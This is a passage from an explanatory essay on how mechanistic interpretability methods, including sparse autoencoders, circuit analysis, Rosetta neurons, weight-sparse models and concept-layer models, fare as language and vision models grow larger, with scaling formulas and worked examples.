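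Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this with a rule called TopK. The autoencoder calculates a strength for every entry, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises only the reconstruction error. In some runs, 90% of the dictionary's entries were dead, meaning that they had stopped activating during training. Two changes to the training procedure reduced this to 7% in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million entries. They trained it on 40 billion tokens, using activations from a layer five sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4.

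The reconstruction error followed a scaling law in the number of entries $n$ and the number active at once, $k$:

$$\text{error} \approx \underbrace{e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-0.017-0.042\ln k}}_{\text{shrinks as the dictionary grows}} + \underbrace{e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}}_{\text{remains}}$$

The error is the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary doesn't reproduce. The formula gives these values:

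| Dictionary entries | Error with 32 active | Error with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 42% | 34% |
| 1 million | 36% | 28% |
| 16.8 million | 30% | 23% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 18% |

With 32 active entries, a dictionary ten times larger removes only about 31% of the error that increasing its size can remove. The error that no increase in size can remove may be noise, or structure that a sparse list of features can't describe.

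The same team trained dictionaries on a series of smaller models with GPT-4's architecture. With 32 active entries, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. This is the most direct evidence that coverage gets harder with model size. It may overstate the problem, because a larger model could have more features active at once, and a fixed limit of 32 would then put it at a disadvantage.

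### What the dictionaries miss

Researchers can judge a dictionary by replacing the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. They often compare this drop with the drop from setting the activations to zero. By this standard, the 16-million-entry dictionary recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. But setting a whole layer to zero harms prediction so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues therefore prefer a comparison with models trained using less computation. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

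By the Chinchilla formula, a model trained with a tenth of the computation has about 50% more reducible loss. The part of a single GPT-4 layer that the dictionary missed therefore lowers the loss as much as a tenfold increase in training computation does, which is the kind of improvement that a theory of model size should explain.

For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model of undisclosed size. Many entries had a clear meaning. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the dictionary was trained only on text. Others each responded to a single concept in several languages. Strengthening or weakening an entry often changed the model's output as the entry's description suggested.

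The dictionaries reproduced at least 65% of the variation in the activations, with fewer than 300 entries active on an average token. But the share of dead entries rose from 2% in the dictionary with 1 million entries to 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. A 32-fold increase in nominal size therefore produced only about 11 times as many live entries, roughly 12 million.

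Templeton and colleagues also found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries to get their own entries. If Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues are right that larger models mainly add rare features, dictionaries are most likely to miss the features that larger models add.

Researchers don't normally know a language model's true features, so they can't check whether a clear entry matches anything the model uses. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) avoided this problem in *Sparse Transformer* by training a small model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer can be active at once. Its neurons are easy to interpret and serve as known features for checking entries.

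They then trained a sparse autoencoder of the same size and sparsity on one layer's output. It reproduced about 96% of the variation. But when they matched each neuron's output direction with the most similar dictionary entry, the average cosine similarity was only 0.465, compared with about 0.24 for a dictionary of random directions. A transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input instead of copying the output, reached 0.709. According to Shi and colleagues, sparse autoencoders whose directions have barely moved from their random starting point score close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

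Dictionaries of this size also take a lot of labour to interpret. At one minute each, the 16 million entries would take one person more than a century of full-time work. Researchers therefore ask language models to describe the entries and score the descriptions, but the scoring can be too lenient. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The description "stop" scored highly because it covered every case in which the feature was active, though it also covered many in which the feature was inactive. They expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and their entries become more specific.

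### A circuit in a model with 70 billion parameters

Dictionaries list features, whereas circuit analysis tries to work out how a model uses them. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied it to the largest Chinchilla model, which has 70 billion parameters. They studied multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, because smaller models fail at one part of the task:

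| Parameters | Accuracy when choosing a letter | Accuracy when scored on the answer's text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Random guessing would score 25%. The 7-billion-parameter model knows some of the answers but can't match them to their letters. Lieberum and colleagues think this ability appears late because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because it is hard for a network to learn. This fits Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues' account, in which small models fail to learn rare tasks that they could learn if trained on those tasks alone.

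The 70-billion model has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers. Each of these components adds directly to the scores for A, B, C and D, so the researchers could calculate its contribution separately. They found that 45 components supplied 80% of the total positive contribution to the correct letter. Copying these components' activations from one question into the model's run on another recovered almost all of its ability to pick the first question's letter.

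Several of the 45 components were attention heads that attend to the letter beside the correct answer and copy it to the output. On ordinary questions, three dimensions were enough to describe how such a head selects a letter. These dimensions seemed to represent a position in a list, such as "third item". But when the researchers replaced A to D with random letters, this description only partly explained the heads' behaviour.

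The standard tools therefore worked on a model hundreds of times larger than those in most earlier circuit studies. But the explanation covers only the last step, on six topics where the model does especially well, and leaves out how the model determines which answer is right. The study also didn't trace the circuit in the 7-billion-parameter model, so we don't know which part of the circuit the smaller model lacks.

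### Tracing circuits through features and neurons

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic combined dictionaries with circuit analysis in a method called circuit tracing. It replaces the MLP layers with transcoders and produces a graph of how the features influence each other on one prompt. In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a certain city, and the graph showed an intermediate step in which the model identified the state. Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and wrote that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the graphs leave out part of the model's computation.

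Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether circuit tracing needs transcoders or other dictionaries at all. They searched for circuits made of ordinary MLP neurons in the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are". They measured a circuit's quality by

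$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})},$$

where $m$ is the correct verb's lead over the wrong one. For "circuit", they froze every neuron outside the circuit at its average activation, and for "nothing" they froze them all. If the lead is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything frozen and 3.8 with only the circuit running, faithfulness is 95%. They also froze the circuit alone, to check that the model then failed.

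About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, as good as those from circuits of the same size built from sparse-autoencoder features. Earlier studies found much larger neuron circuits, partly because they measured the MLP layer's output, where the neurons' signals are already mixed. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues also repeated the city-and-capital example and found small groups of neurons that represent the state.

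Using neurons directly avoids having to train a dictionary for each new model, which takes more work as models grow. But the neurons are still hard to interpret. Only a few may matter for one grammatical choice, but each can have unrelated roles in other sentences. A circuit of 200 neurons explains one behaviour on one kind of input, and a larger model has more behaviours to explain.

### Whether neurons are clearer in larger models

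Larger models have more neurons to devote to individual features, so their neurons could be clearer. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) found that a minority of neurons become clearer as models grow. They ran pairs of separately trained models on the same inputs and looked for neurons that were each other's closest match, which they call Rosetta neurons. They compared language models with 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and image models with 80 million to 5 billion.

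The number of Rosetta neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. With an exponent of 0.6, this 50-fold increase would give about ten times as many Rosetta neurons, but their share of all neurons would fall to a fifth of what it was.

Rosetta neurons also became more selective as the models grew. In language models, each one promoted a narrower set of tokens, while the other neurons remained unselective. For image models, GPT-5.4 judged whether the pictures that most activated each neuron shared a single feature. As model size increased, the share of neurons that passed this test rose among Rosetta neurons and fell among the rest.

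Dravid and colleagues explain the split with a budget. They rank features by importance, so that the feature of rank $r$ has importance $r^{-\beta}$, and let $s_r$ be how well a single neuron isolates it from the others. A network with $N$ neurons then maximises

$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N,$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. At the optimum, the marginal benefit $r^{-\beta}/(1+s_r)$ is the same for every feature that gets part of the budget. This gives $s_r = (r_0/r)^{\beta} - 1$ up to a cut-off rank $r_0$, and zero beyond it. For large networks, the cut-off grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, so $\beta = 2$ would produce an exponent of 0.5. If the cut-off is at rank 11, quadrupling the number of neurons moves it to rank 21:

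| Feature's rank | Isolation with $N$ neurons | Isolation with $4N$ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 440 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 16.6 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 |

If a feature needs an isolation of 2 to produce a recognisable neuron, quadrupling the size of the network only doubles the number of recognisable neurons, from 6 to 12. Most of the added capacity makes already clear features clearer.

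The newly isolated features should also be less important ones. Consistent with this, in the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same data, Rosetta neurons in larger models responded more often to specialised text such as code and mathematics. One neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter model picked out JavaScript functions almost perfectly from a collection in several programming languages. Dravid and colleagues acknowledge that the selectivity measures are only proxies for clarity, but the JavaScript test doesn't depend on them.

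### Conflicting results from image models

People found larger image models no easier to interpret than smaller ones in a study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. The study collected more than 130,000 responses about neurons and similar units in nine models. Participants saw pictures that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more. They were right about 80% of the time for every model. They did slightly better on GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest model, with 6.8 million parameters, than on the newest ones.

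In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in this test. They repeated it for two of the models but replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones that reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60% for one model and 54% for the other, probably by working out what the unit did not respond to. The ranking of the two models reverses when their scores are measured from these baselines.

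Colin and colleagues designed a test without this shortcut, in which participants click where they think a feature appears in a new picture. They used features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. Only two of the models differed mainly in size. Both were ordinary image classifiers, and the larger scored 86 while the smaller scored 80.3. Four newer general-purpose models, similar in size to the larger classifier, scored between 71 and 79.7. How a model is trained therefore seems to matter at least as much as its size. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that, on automatic measures, vision transformers and smaller, less accurate convolutional networks are usually harder to interpret.

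The results of Zimmermann and colleagues are compatible with those of Dravid and colleagues, because Zimmermann and colleagues picked units at random and most units aren't Rosetta neurons. For example, 20% of the neurons in a small model might be Rosetta neurons, with half of those and 10% of the others clear. In a larger model, only 10% might be Rosetta neurons, with 80% of those and 8% of the others clear. The overall share of clear neurons would then fall from 18% to 15%, even though a larger share of the Rosetta neurons would be clear. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested only models with up to 89 million parameters, whereas the trend in Dravid and colleagues' image models continues to 5 billion.

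### Training a model to have small circuits

Researchers can train a model whose circuits are easier to find, instead of searching for circuits in a finished model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

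Researchers compared a sparse model with an ordinary one on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of each model as they could while it still did the task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller in the sparse model than in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. The sparse model's circuit for quotation marks had nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string.

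Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. In a list of 10 tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2. In a list of 40 tokens, two give only 0.05, which is closer to the value for a short flat list. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. Understanding a mechanism in one model therefore revealed a weakness in others, which is stronger evidence of understanding than a readable description of a neuron.

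Making a model wider can help interpretability if the number of nonzero weights stays the same. When Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this, the models predicted code better and had smaller circuits. A wider model has more possible places for its few connections. Ordinary scaling also increases the number of nonzero weights, and the researchers had trouble keeping the circuits small beyond a few tens of millions of them.

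Interpreting circuits by hand also takes a lot of work. The researchers interpreted only three, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a working day on each. Sparse models are so inefficient to train and run that the researchers don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. The researchers are therefore experimenting with bridges, which translate between the activations of a sparse model and an ordinary one so that the sparse model can serve as a readable copy of the ordinary one, but the results are preliminary.

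### Building concepts into a model

The company Guide Labs has taken this idea to a larger scale. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model that learned a list of named concepts during training. To create the list, they used an automatic system to label millions of documents, then merged the labels into more than 33,000 concepts. A second system marked where these concepts occur in over a trillion tokens of training text.

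A concept layer sits between the main network and the output. It splits the network's final activations into a sum of concept directions $v_i$ with strengths $c_i$, plus a remainder $u$ for everything that has no name. The score of a possible token $y$ is then

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_i c_i\,(v_i \cdot w_y) + u \cdot w_y,$$

where $w_y$ is the token's output vector. A user can therefore see exactly how much each concept contributed to a word, and can change the output by raising or lowering $c_i$. This is complete coverage of the last step only. The main network that calculates the strengths is still a transformer, and the formula doesn't explain how it arrives at them.

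Madsen and colleagues measured the concept layer's performance penalty by training models with and without it over three orders of magnitude of computation. They report that the layer shifts the scaling exponents by a small, fixed amount, and that the penalty doesn't grow with scale. But a fixed shift in an exponent can produce a growing penalty. If the exponent of the reducible loss fell by 0.005, for example, that loss would be 3.5% higher than with the original exponent after a thousandfold increase in computation, and 7% higher after a millionfold increase. The concept layer holds 4% of the parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model, and a smaller share in larger models.

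Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much training computation. The model is therefore usable, but the comparison doesn't show how much the concept layer lowers its score, because the models also differ in data and architecture.

More surprisingly, interpretability improved with scale on all four of Guide Labs' measures. Larger models identified the labelled concepts more accurately, separated named from unnamed content more cleanly, relied more on concepts for their predictions, and had concept directions that better matched their labels. But the company designed both the measures and the model. Identifying concepts is also partly an ordinary ability, so one would expect larger models to do it better, just as they predict text better. None of the four measures tests whether a person who reads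 the concepts can predict the model's behaviour on unfamiliar input.

A model trained on 33,000 human concepts may also generalise differently from one that formed its own, in which case we could learn little about ordinary models from its explanations. Researchers could check this with the pairs of models from the scaling experiments. If the versions with and without the concept layer gave the same answers to questions unlike their training data, including the same wrong answers, the layer probably had little effect on how they generalise.
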